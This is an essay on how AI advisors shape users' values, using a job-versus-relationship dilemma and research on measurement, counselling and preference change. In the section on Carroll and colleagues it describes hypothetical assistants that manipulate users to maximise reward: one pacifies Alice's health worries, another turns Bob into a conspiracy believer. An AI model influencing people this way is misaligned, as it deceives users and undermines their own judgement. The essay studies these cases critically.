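A stronger test would be to change the dialogue and see which answers stay the same. Researchers could write 12 versions of the conversation about the job offer, covering every combination of question order (career first or partner first), framing ("100 days together" or "265 days apart") and model (any of three). Each participant would go through several versions and, after each one, rate how much their relationship and their career matter. The score would be the relationship rating minus the career rating, so it is positive when the relationship is rated higher.

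Generalizability theory is a statistical method for finding where differences between scores come from. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains how to use it when language models grade students' writing, since a grade can depend on the prompt and the model as well as on the student. In the test proposed here, people give the scores, and the dialogues may distort them. Researchers would split the variance, a measure of how much scores differ, into four parts. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

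| Source of variance | Example | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | Some people put their relationship further ahead than others do, whichever dialogue they have | 0.50 |
| Dialogue | One version moves everyone towards their career | 0.10 |
| Person by dialogue | One version moves some people towards their career and others towards their relationship | 0.20 |
| Error | Someone is tired or presses the wrong button | 0.15 |

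Participants would have to repeat some versions so that researchers could distinguish a person's particular reaction to a dialogue from a careless answer.

Dependability is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between people. If each person's score is an average over *n* dialogues, the other three parts shrink in proportion:

dependability = person ÷ [person + (dialogue + person by dialogue + error) ÷ *n*]

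With these numbers:

- one dialogue: 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.45) = 0.50 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.53
- average of three dialogues: 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.15) = 0.50 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.77

*Life satisfaction, psychological stress, and present-moment attention*, which applies the same method to students' wellbeing, treats 0.75 as acceptable. By that standard, one dialogue would be too unreliable and three would be just reliable enough.

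The difference matters most to people who are nearly undecided. Suppose someone's average score over all possible versions is 0.3, slightly in favour of their relationship. If the distortions follow a bell curve, a single dialogue has about a 33% chance of putting their career first. Averaging three dialogues reduces that chance to about 22%.

Researchers who only want to rank people by devotion to their partner can leave out the 0.10 for dialogue, because a push that affects everyone equally doesn't change the ranking. *Beyond classical metrics* calls the result a generalizability coefficient, which is a relative measure, whereas dependability is an absolute one. Dependability is the right measure for the person with the job offer, who needs to know which of their own values comes first. A push towards career could reverse that answer even if it affected everyone else too.

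Repeating the same conversation with the same AI would be a poor substitute for varying it. In Kishore's simulated example, a model's grades were consistent when it regraded the same texts with the same prompt, with reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.94. But the dependability of a single grade was only 0.67 when the calculation included other prompts and models. If the person with the job offer asks the same AI the same question twice and gets the same summary, they learn little about whether another AI would agree.

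The illustrative numbers may exaggerate the influence of dialogue. With them, people's scores after two different versions would correlate at 0.50 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.59. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) cites average correlations of 0.75 between value ratings taken six weeks apart and 0.56 between those taken one to two years apart. The example therefore assumes that changing the dialogue shifts people's answers almost as much as a year or two does. But those surveys asked about general values, and a ranking of two values for a particular decision is probably easier to shift.

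### A push that every model shares

Averaging over dialogues removes only the influences that differ between them. If every model moved everyone's score 0.3 points towards career, the dependability would still be 0.77, and the average score would be wrong by 0.3 points no matter how many models the researchers used.

A shared bias can even make the results look better. Kishore built a preference for long texts into all the simulated models. Every model then gave higher grades to students who wrote more, so the calculation counted the effect of the bias as a real difference between students. If every AI encouraged ambition most in people who write a lot about work, that effect would also appear under "person".

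Different models probably share some biases. All three models in Rahman and colleagues' experiment moved people towards personal focus, and the three that Chen and colleagues tested favoured growth over connection even in dilemmas from a forum about friendship. Models also make similar mistakes on questions with known answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three forecasts removes only about 15% of the error variance, rather than the two thirds it would remove if the errors were independent.

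Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong in one set of questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. It also found that more accurate models had more errors in common. Influencing someone's values is different from making a factual error, so these figures are only a rough guide.

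Researchers could detect a push shared by the models by adding a group that has no dialogue, a group that talks to a human counsellor, and a group whose AI is instructed to give more space to relationships. If all the ordinary AI groups ended up further towards career than the group with no dialogue, the researchers would know the models had moved people. They would still have to find out whether the models had misled people or helped them notice something.

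### Answers that carry over

Participants in this test would remember their earlier answers. Someone whose first dialogue began with their career might say that their career comes first, then repeat this in the next two dialogues to be consistent. The students in Ariely and colleagues' experiments similarly based orderly answers on an arbitrary first price. If everyone repeated their first answer, each person's three scores would be identical and dependability would be 1, even if the first dialogue had entirely determined those answers.

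Researchers therefore also need to randomise the order in which each person has the dialogues, as Rahman and colleagues did with the six possible sequences of their dilemmas. They can then fairly compare the answers people give after their first dialogue, because nobody has an earlier answer to repeat. People can still repeat themselves after later dialogues, so leaving several weeks between dialogues would also help.

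The random order provides another test if half the participants start with the career-first version, half start with the partner-first version, and everyone completes both. If people are finding a ranking they already had, the two groups should end up with similar average scores. If they construct a ranking in the first dialogue and then keep to it, the groups' averages should still differ after both dialogues.

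Even a dependable score doesn't show that a value existed before someone asked about it. The "person" part includes any difference that existed before the test, even a priority someone constructed in a conversation with an AI a year earlier. The calculation could show that the new dialogues did not create this priority, but not how it began. It could also produce a precise average for someone with no settled ranking, because an average over many dialogues may only describe how that person tends to respond when an AI asks.

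### Before and after the dialogue

Researchers should also ask for people's priorities before the dialogue, preferably after giving them the facts about the decision, so that the effect of learning, for example, the rent in a new city isn't mistaken for a change in values. The early question could itself influence people, so researchers should ask it of only a random half of the participants. If the two halves give different answers later, the early question affected those answers.

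Researchers should then ask again weeks or months later, without showing people the AI's summary. They need the group with no dialogue for comparison, because people's values change somewhat anyway. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) measured 20 values in 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart, and found an average correlation of 0.55. Most values were more stable in people who considered them important. For achievement, the estimated correlation was 0.33 at the 20th percentile of importance and 0.90 at the 80th. For caring about the people close to them, it was 0.50 at both. So if a dialogue raised the importance of someone's career from low to moderate, we should expect some drift even without further influence.

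Another test is to present the best case against the ranking people have reached. Someone who now puts their relationship first would hear the strongest argument for going, and someone who puts their career first would hear the strongest argument for staying. The argument should use only facts they already know, because changing one's mind over a new fact doesn't mean one had no values before. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* describes strong attitudes as ones that last, resist challenge and affect behaviour, though a strong attitude is not necessarily an old one.

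Finally, researchers can look at what people do later. Lake and colleagues cite one of their earlier studies, in which the importance of tradition correlated with traditional behaviour two years later at 0.66 among people who valued tradition highly, but only 0.20 among those who valued it little. Whether the person accepts the job offer is a poor measure, because the dialogue may have caused that choice, and the choice will shape what they do afterwards. Decisions the dialogue never touched would be a better measure, such as whether the person cancels a work trip when their partner is ill. Researchers could then check whether people's answers before or after the dialogue predicted these decisions better.

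### What each position predicts

| Test | Discovery | Construction | Articulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different dialogues | Good dialogues lead each person to the same ranking | Rankings follow question order, framing and model | People name the same values but rank close ones differently |
| Answers before the dialogue | People correct mistakes, whichever good dialogue they have | People move towards whatever the dialogue emphasised | Vague answers become more definite without contradicting what people cared about |
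| Asking again months later | The corrected ranking lasts | The ranking fades unless people rehearse it or act on it | The broad values last, and some of the new wording does too |
| Best opposing case | People keep their ranking if they learn no new facts | People who have not yet settled on a ranking follow the latest argument | People reject some descriptions of themselves but accept several others |
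| Later conduct | Answers after the dialogue predict new decisions better than earlier answers did | Answers after the dialogue predict little unless people have since acted on them | Answers predict which values people take seriously, but not how they settle close conflicts |

Several of these results would fit more than one position. A ranking that lasts for months could be an old one that the dialogue uncovered or a new one that the person has repeated to friends. People could be persuaded by the opposing case because they had no ranking, or because it reminded them of something they cared about.

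Combinations of results would be more decisive. Suppose different dialogues led people to the same new ranking, the ranking lasted without reminders, and it was better than their earlier answers at predicting decisions that no dialogue had mentioned. A defender of construction would struggle to explain why the dialogues agreed, provided that researchers had ruled out the possibility that they all pushed people toward that ranking. If people's first dialogue still determined their ranking months after they had gone through all the others, the discovery view would be hard to defend, even if each person had become perfectly consistent.

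A defender of the articulation view especially should say in advance which descriptions a person ought to reject, because a mixture of stable and unstable answers is easy to explain afterwards. For example, each person could write about past decisions before the dialogue, and independent readers could mark which of several possible descriptions that account ruled out. The view would fail if people accepted the ruled-out descriptions as readily as the others.

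The person with the job offer can try a smaller version of the test, though they can't split their answers into variance components, because that requires many people. Before opening a chat, they can write down how much their relationship and their career each matter to them. They can then have one conversation that starts with the job and, some days later, another with a different AI that starts with their partner. A week after that, they can ask a friend for the best case against their ranking. If their relationship comes first every time, they have better evidence than any single summary could give them. If the answer depends on which subject came up first, the two values are probably close in importance, and the person should not let either AI's summary decide.

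## When an advisor who shapes values is still legitimate

A dialogue can help create a value without wronging anyone. People change what they care about through friends, teachers and books, and are often glad they did. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. So an advisor can fail the person with the job offer by influencing them too little or too much.

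How much influence is too much depends partly on where values come from. On the discovery view, the person already has a ranking of career and relationship, so an advisor who shifts their answer has either corrected a mistake or introduced one. This view can still excuse a lot of influence, because an advisor who claims to know someone's true ranking better than they do could also claim the right to steer them towards it. Sugden distrusted appeals to a "true self" for this reason. On the construction view, there is no earlier ranking to distort, but the advisor shares responsibility for the one that emerges. On the articulation view, the advisor may help settle what the person's values leave open, but must not talk them out of something they already care about by describing it badly.

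### Four kinds of doctor

Doctors faced this problem long before chatbots existed. *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) describes four ideals of how a doctor should treat a patient's values.

| Model | The patient's values | The doctor's role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paternalistic | Objective, and shared with the doctor | Guardian |
| Informative | Fixed, and known to the patient | Technical expert |
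| Interpretive | Half-formed and conflicting, so the doctor helps to elucidate them | Counsellor |
| Deliberative | Open to development through moral discussion | Friend or teacher |

They illustrated the models with a recently divorced 43-year-old woman who has gone back to work and has breast cancer that has not spread. The interpretive doctor talks with her about her wishes, then suggests that she wants to fight the cancer but also to keep a healthy self-image and have time outside the hospital, which points to radiotherapy without chemotherapy. The doctor asks "Do I understand you?" and offers to talk again in a few days. The deliberative doctor recommends that she join a trial of chemotherapy, partly because it would help women who get cancer in the future, a reason she might never have raised herself.

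Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model. They argue that autonomy means more than choosing according to one's values, because people can also ask whether those values are worth having, often with someone else's help. They also worry that an interpretive doctor with little time or skill may mistake their own values for the patient's, and that an overwhelmed patient may accept them. An AI's closing summary carries the same risk. When a doctor openly argues for a clinical trial, the patient at least knows that someone is trying to persuade her.

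But Emanuel and Emanuel let the doctor argue only about values that bear on health, where the doctor has some standing. Even there, critics object that doctors have no special knowledge of how health ranks against other values, and that a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on which doctor she happens to see. An AI discussing a job and a relationship has no comparable authority. Emanuel and Emanuel also accept the interpretive model for patients whose values are clear but in conflict. Their example is a 65-year-old woman who had decided against more chemotherapy if her leukaemia returned, and then relapsed a few months before the birth of her first grandchild. The person with the job offer is in a similar position, so an AI should probably start as an interpreter, despite the risk of disguised influence.

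In *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the breast cancer case and descriptions of the four doctor models, and asked it to write a conversation between doctor and patient for each. The four doctors sound different, but a style of advice doesn't determine its content. GPT-4's paternalistic doctor insisted on removing the whole breast, whereas Emanuel and Emanuel's had wanted to remove only the lump and add radiotherapy, because survival was the same and the cosmetic result was better.

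The interpretive conversation shows how easily a doctor who is helping a patient clarify her values can end up steering her. When the patient says that her work and children matter most, the doctor asks how she feels about "more aggressive treatments like chemotherapy" and says they might affect her daily life and work, but doesn't mention any benefit. She says she is worried. The doctor then sums up that she would prefer to avoid chemotherapy, and she agrees, but GPT-4 wrote both sides of the conversation. In the published excerpts, the deliberative doctor asks which values "resonate" but never argues that one is worthier than another, so GPT-4 made the interpretive and deliberative models more alike than Emanuel and Emanuel did. Zohny and colleagues present the conversations as a demonstration and acknowledge that no real patients took part.

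### The counsellor who doesn't direct

An advisor might hope to avoid the problem by never suggesting anything. Carl Rogers, whose ideas informed values clarification in schools, built a form of psychotherapy on this hope. *Client-Centered Therapy* quotes his central hypothesis, that people have within themselves "vast resources for self-understanding" that they can draw on in the right psychological climate. The therapist was to provide that climate by being genuine, accepting and empathic, and to let the client set the direction.

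The psychologist Charles Truax (1966), in *Reinforcement and Nonreinforcement in Rogersian Psychotherapy*, tested whether Rogers managed to accept everything a client said equally. Raters judged recorded excerpts from one long and successful therapy that Rogers had conducted. They rated nine features of what the client said, such as how much insight it showed, and separately rated how empathic, warm or directive Rogers was in reply. If Rogers had accepted everything equally, his replies should not have varied with these features, but they varied with five of the nine. For example, he responded more favourably when the client showed insight or spoke in a style like his own. Four of these five features changed during the therapy in the direction he had favoured, while only one of the other four changed.

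The study followed a single client, and Rogers may have responded warmly to signs of a recovery that was already under way. Insight and style of speech are also not values. But the study is good evidence that a therapist who sincerely tries not to direct a client can still respond selectively, and that the client can learn from an approving "mm-hm" as well as from advice.

In *Changes in Some Moral Values Following Psychotherapy*, David Rosenthal (1955) studied values directly. He followed 12 patients and found that those who improved tended to move towards their therapists' views on matters such as sex, aggression and authority. A later review, *Values in Psychotherapy* (1996), reports that treatment goes better when patients and therapists have similar but not identical values. Neither finding proves that therapists caused the changes. Patients may come to share some of their therapists'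 views because they are getting better, and therapists may be quicker to see improvement in patients who have come to agree with them.

By the late 1950s, more counsellors were writing that they could not keep their values out of their work, and some argued for disclosing those values to clients. The same conclusion seems right for AI, since Rahman and colleagues found that even models instructed to recommend nothing shifted people's priorities. An AI is also easier to check than Rogers was. A developer could test whether a model writes longer or warmer replies when people mention ambition than when they mention their families, and publish the result.

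If no advisor can be neutral, people need another way to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. Four standards worth testing are consent, approval afterwards, fair process and robustness.

### Consent to being influenced

Zohny and colleagues discuss letting patients choose which of the four doctors they want, including how much persuasion they are willing to accept. The person with the job offer could likewise ask an AI to list considerations only, to reflect their values back, or to argue with them. The choice matters because someone who asks for an argument can prepare for persuasion, which they would have no reason to expect if they had asked for a list.

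Zohny and colleagues worry, though, that patients will pick whichever style of doctor confirms what they already think. A patient who trusts their own judgement may choose the informative doctor, who won't challenge a false assumption, and a patient who tends to defer may choose one who tells them what to do. At present, patients meet doctors with various styles more or less at random, which may protect them from this. As a remedy, Zohny and colleagues built a chatbot that explains the strengths and weaknesses of each style and helps patients choose. But the chatbot's wording and the order in which it describes the styles can also influence the choice that was supposed to make later influence acceptable.

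Consent also has limits. Someone who agrees to "a conversation about what matters to me" hasn't agreed to come out of it caring more about achievement, unless they were told this might happen. An advisor that knows its questions tend to push people in a particular direction should say so before asking for consent. Even then, consent to an honest argument doesn't cover invented facts or pressure to keep talking.

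### Approval afterwards

An advisor's influence on a person's values may be legitimate as long as the person approves of it later. Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of a value after considering it and how they came to hold it. This standard is attractive because it leaves the final judgement to the person. It would also allow for changes that nobody could have fully understood beforehand, such as learning to love classical music.

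The main objection is that the influence can also produce the approval. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly, feels no guilt and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified. If later approval were enough to make influence legitimate, the assistant would have done nothing wrong.

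Paternalistic doctors have long relied on the same reasoning, expecting patients to eventually be thankful for decisions they would have refused at the time. The standard can also be too harsh. Someone might regret a priority they reached freely and for good reasons, just because the job turned out to be dull.

The standard works better if the person approves of the process as well as the result. The AI could tell them that it had asked about the job first, that it had introduced the subject of regret, and that "growth" was its word. If they still wanted to put their career first, their approval would be stronger evidence of legitimacy than contentment with the result. It wouldn't be conclusive, because an advisor could also teach someone to approve of its methods. Disapproval is more informative, because a person who is dismayed to learn how they arrived at a priority has good reason to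 reconsider it.

### A fair process

A third approach is to judge the advisor's process, without waiting to see what the person thinks later. Payne and colleagues did this for surveys with their "building code" for constructing preferences. In a fair process, an advisor would at least disclose how it frames the decision, present balanced considerations, leave room for the person to contest what it says, and have no stake in the result.

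The doctors Emanuel and Emanuel describe already do some of this. The deliberative doctor tells the patient that he is not involved in the trial he recommends, so she knows he gains nothing if she joins. The interpretive doctor offers to talk again in a few days, which gives her time to disagree.

Disclosure is the easiest of these to provide, but it may not protect anyone. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments, warning people about a biased writing assistant didn't stop it from changing their attitudes. Disclosure is more useful when it invites people to correct the advisor. For example, an advisor could say "I have mentioned five points about the job and two about your partner, so what have I missed about her?" instead of "my answers may contain bias."

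Balance is hard to define. A list with five considerations on each side might still be lopsided if those about the job are vivid and those about the partner are bland. Giving each side equal space would also mislead if most of what mattered to this person lay on one side. A workable test is whether someone who favoured the other option would accept the list as a fair statement of their case.

An AI has no career to advance, but the company that runs it may have a stake in what the person decides. A company that earns more when people keep talking has a reason to prefer that they leave a dilemma unresolved, and one that sells job advertisements has a reason to prefer that they value ambition. The person can't see these incentives in the conversation, so the company has to disclose them.

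Being able to contest the AI's influence matters most because it provides a safeguard if everything else fails. Influence that someone can interrupt and reverse is much less troubling than influence they can only discover afterwards. The person should be able to stop, reject the AI's framing of the decision, and return to it later without finding that the AI has built on a priority they doubted. Asking at the end whether the summary sounds right is not enough.

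These standards don't require anyone to know the person's true values, so they suit the construction view especially well. Their weakness is that two equally fair conversations could still lead the same person to opposite rankings.

### Other routes to the same value

A robustness standard addresses this weakness. Under this standard, a value that emerges from a dialogue is legitimate if the person would also have reached it by other fair routes, such as a conversation that began with their partner, a talk with a sensible friend, or a month of thinking alone. The value would then not depend on how one conversation happened to go.

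It is too strict to require that all influence lead people only to values they would have reached by every fair route. Someone may love classical music only because a teacher once played them the right piece. Most routes through their life would not have led to that love, but nobody thinks the teacher wronged them. Someone who cares almost equally about their career and their relationship may also have no ranking of the two that every fair route would reach, so an AI that had to wait for one could never help them decide.

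Robustness is not sufficient for legitimacy either. It is wrong for an AI to deceive someone with an invented statistic, even if that person would have reached the same priority anyway.

The standard is more useful as a limit on what an advisor may claim. An AI that has seen the same priority emerge from several different conversations can reasonably tell the person that the priority seems to be theirs. After only one conversation, it should say that the conversation led to that priority. The influence may be acceptable in both cases, but it would be misleading to tell the person after one conversation that they have discovered what they really value.

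### When the judgement itself can change

Carroll and colleagues show why it is difficult for engineers to write down a goal that would make an AI respect all this. Developers usually train an AI to maximise a reward, a number that represents how much people like what it does, and treat people's preferences as fixed. In Carroll and colleagues' model, preferences can change. The symbol *θ* stands for a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and *R*<sub>θ</sub> is the reward that a person in that state would give to an action. The AI's actions can change *θ*, and therefore the standard by which the person judges the AI.

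Their simplest example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him one, he becomes a believer and wants more. At the first step, Bob rates being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. Once he believes, he rates each further one at +100. Suppose the AI maximises the total of Bob's ratings at the time he gives them:

total = *R*<sub>θ at step 1</sub> + *R*<sub>θ at step 2</sub> + *R*<sub>θ at step 3</sub> + …

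After three steps of conspiracy theories, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than the AI would get by leaving Bob alone. The AI does best by changing him, even though no one told it to. Judging every step by Bob's original preferences would solve the problem in this case. But if Bob had started as a believer, the AI would keep him a believer under the same rule, even if he later began to doubt.

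Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals, each of which gives authority to a different set of preferences.

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
| --- | --- |
| The person at each moment | The AI gains by making them easier to please |
| The person at the end | Their earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | They can't outgrow their first preferences |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on that |
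| The person at each moment, but the AI must not alter how their preferences develop | Often only inaction qualifies |
| The person at the next moment only | The AI ignores later costs, as with clickbait |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every state of mind the person could reach, each of which must find the AI at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

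The third row has problems besides stagnation. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry, and he will then hate it. Serving a person's original preferences can therefore change those preferences and make the person miserable.

The last goal in the table is the most careful. Carroll and colleagues call a way of acting "unambiguously desirable" if every state of mind the person could reach would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. In the job case, a future self who moved and loves leading a team may disagree with one who stayed and is glad of it. Advice that makes either choice more likely could look worse than silence to one of them. The AI could still correct a mistake about rents in the new city or suggest asking for a delayed start,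 which both selves might welcome, but it could hardly help the person decide what matters most.

Each of the eight goals therefore either rewards some undesirable influence or restricts the AI so much that it can do little. Carroll and colleagues prove this with small invented cases, which show that each goal can fail but not how often it would fail in practice. They also assume that the AI knows exactly what the person prefers and how those preferences will change, so better knowledge would not remove the difficulty. The AI would still have to be told which preferences to serve when a person's earlier and later ones conflict.

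Carroll and colleagues also note that the same mathematics can describe good influence. If the AI introduces Bob to something worthwhile that he had wrongly expected to hate, the numbers might be identical, but most people would approve. The numbers show only what Bob prefers before and after, not whether the AI informed him or wore him down, which is a good reason to judge the process as well as the result. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

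### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI will change people's preferences and try to limit how. In their proposal, an AI would try to improve a person's well-being, as best it could estimate it, while meeting five requirements:

- Inner coherence: the AI should not create lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
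- Reflective endorsement: the person should not look back and wish that things had gone differently.
- Bounded influence: the AI should not change preferences too much or too fast, compared with what would have happened otherwise.
- Epistemic integrity: the AI should not make the factual beliefs behind people's preferences less accurate.
- Empowerment: the less certain the AI is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

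The list of requirements is better than a single goal because an AI that met one requirement through manipulation might violate another. For example, if the AI falsely told the person that most couples survive a move, it would violate epistemic integrity even if the person was grateful later. But several of the requirements are weaker than they look.

An AI could make someone's values more coherent by talking them out of half of what they care about. The person with the job offer would feel less conflict if they came to see evenings at home as a childish comfort. The students in Simon and colleagues' job experiments also reached a more coherent view as they leaned towards one offer, though they had learned nothing that justified it. Kanwal and Tran measure reflective endorsement from the person's final state of mind, after the AI has influenced it, which is the problem Alice illustrates.

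Bounded influence is the most original requirement. Kanwal and Tran measure influence at time *t* as a distance *d* between two averages:

influence = *d*(average preferences with the AI, average preferences under a baseline)

They then limit both the influence at each step and its total over time. Suppose the person's score is their rating of the relationship minus their rating of their career, and it would be 0 without any conversation. If the AI starts with the job, the score becomes −1, and if it starts with the partner, +1. If the AI tosses a coin to decide where to start, the average score is 0. The formula measures the distance between average scores, so it gives an influence of 0, even though every conversation moves the person by one point. Averaging how far each conversation moves the person would give an influence of 1.

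Even a corrected formula would measure only the size of a shift. If the limit were 0.4 points and the person began at +0.3, the AI could reverse their ranking without exceeding it. The AI might also break the limit by giving them true and important information. The result also depends on the baseline. Almost any useful conversation counts as influence when compared with silence, but it may count as very little when compared with a talk with a good counsellor. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline varies, and that for education it might be a human tutor. They leave open the baseline, the measure of distance and the limits, and say that choosing them involves moral judgement.

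Epistemic integrity is the clearest requirement, but it concerns only facts. "100 days together" and "265 days apart" are equally accurate, so an AI could choose either without making any belief less accurate. Empowerment, or keeping options open, is good advice for the job offer while the person can wait. Once the employer sets a deadline, it is no longer neutral, because delay means staying.

Kanwal and Tran also separate what an AI does from how it presents information and asks questions, and they hold designers responsible for the presentation. This suits an app with fixed menus, but in a conversation, a language model generates most of the presentation itself, including the wording and the order of questions. Designers can still decide what the model must disclose and test how its typical wording and questions affect people.

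### An advisor that can predict the answer

So far, the AI has influenced people without knowing exactly how. Suppose instead that it can predict how its questions will affect a particular person. It expects a 90% chance that they will rank their career highest if it asks about their job first, but only a 20% chance if it asks about their partner first. Choosing the order is then close to choosing the answer, and the AI can't excuse itself by pointing out that both orders are normal. Similarly, a waiter who knows that a customer always orders the first dish mentioned can't claim to have left the choice to the customer.

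The advisor could toss a coin, which would stop it from favouring either answer. But the person would then have a 55% chance of putting their career first and a 45% chance of putting their relationship first, for reasons unrelated to their life. Randomness helps researchers measure an effect, but it does little for someone who has to live with the result.

If the AI predicts that a person would give opposite answers under two fair orderings of the questions, it is better to tell them. They would want to know that they probably have no firm ranking of the two values. They might then look for an option that gives them some of both, ask which choice would be easier to reverse, or commit to one and stop treating the question as a search for their real priority. Telling them will also influence them, and the AI may be able to predict that effect too. But they can examine this influence, whereas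 they would never have noticed the order of the questions.

Prediction can also make an advisor more legitimate. If an AI predicts that a person will give the same answer however it orders its questions, it has some evidence that the answer is robust without having to hold a dozen conversations with them. But this requires accurate predictions, and the experiments on question order measured average effects on groups, which may not apply to a particular person. An AI that relied on a poor prediction to tell someone they had no real preference could unsettle a priority they had held for years.

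A defender of AI advisors can reply that human advisors also choose which questions to ask first. A friend who thinks someone is wasting their talents will ask about the job first, and most people wouldn't call that manipulation. If the AI declines to help, other things will still influence the person's decision, such as a call from a recruiter or an argument at dinner. In a similar point about design, Kanwal and Tran argue that any system that structures an interaction makes some actions easier than others.

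This reply rebuts the demand that an AI have no influence, but it doesn't show that every kind of influence is legitimate. The person knows that their friend has always wanted them to be more ambitious, so they can discount what she says or ask another friend who leans the other way. They know much less about an AI's leanings, and a second AI may share them. An advisor that can foresee its effects also has a duty that the friend doesn't, because she had no idea her question would matter so much.

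### What to tell the person with the job offer

The AI should ask what kind of help the person wants before it raises any considerations. If they want it to argue with them, it can do so openly. If they want help working out what matters, it should tell them that its questions may affect their answer, and mention any direction in which such conversations are known to push people. The AI's maker should tell them if its earnings depend on how long they talk or what they choose.

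The AI should then find out what the person already thinks and keep a visible record of who contributed what. It should not merge "You said you don't want to do this without her" and "I suggested that you might regret turning it down" into one paragraph about what the person values. If it introduces a new ideal, such as helping younger colleagues, it should present it as something to consider, not as something it discovered about the person. It should ask for a ranking only after the person has had the chance to add to both sides.

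The AI should present its summary as an interpretation, alongside the best rival account that fits what the person has said, and let them reject both. If they ask which is true and the AI has only this one conversation as evidence, it should say it can't tell. If they ask what it would do, it can give an opinion, with its reasons and the strongest objection to them, and make clear that the opinion is not a finding about who they are.

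The AI should then give the person time to think. If they come back the next day and say their partner matters more than they had admitted, the AI should start from that rather than from the summary it wrote the night before.
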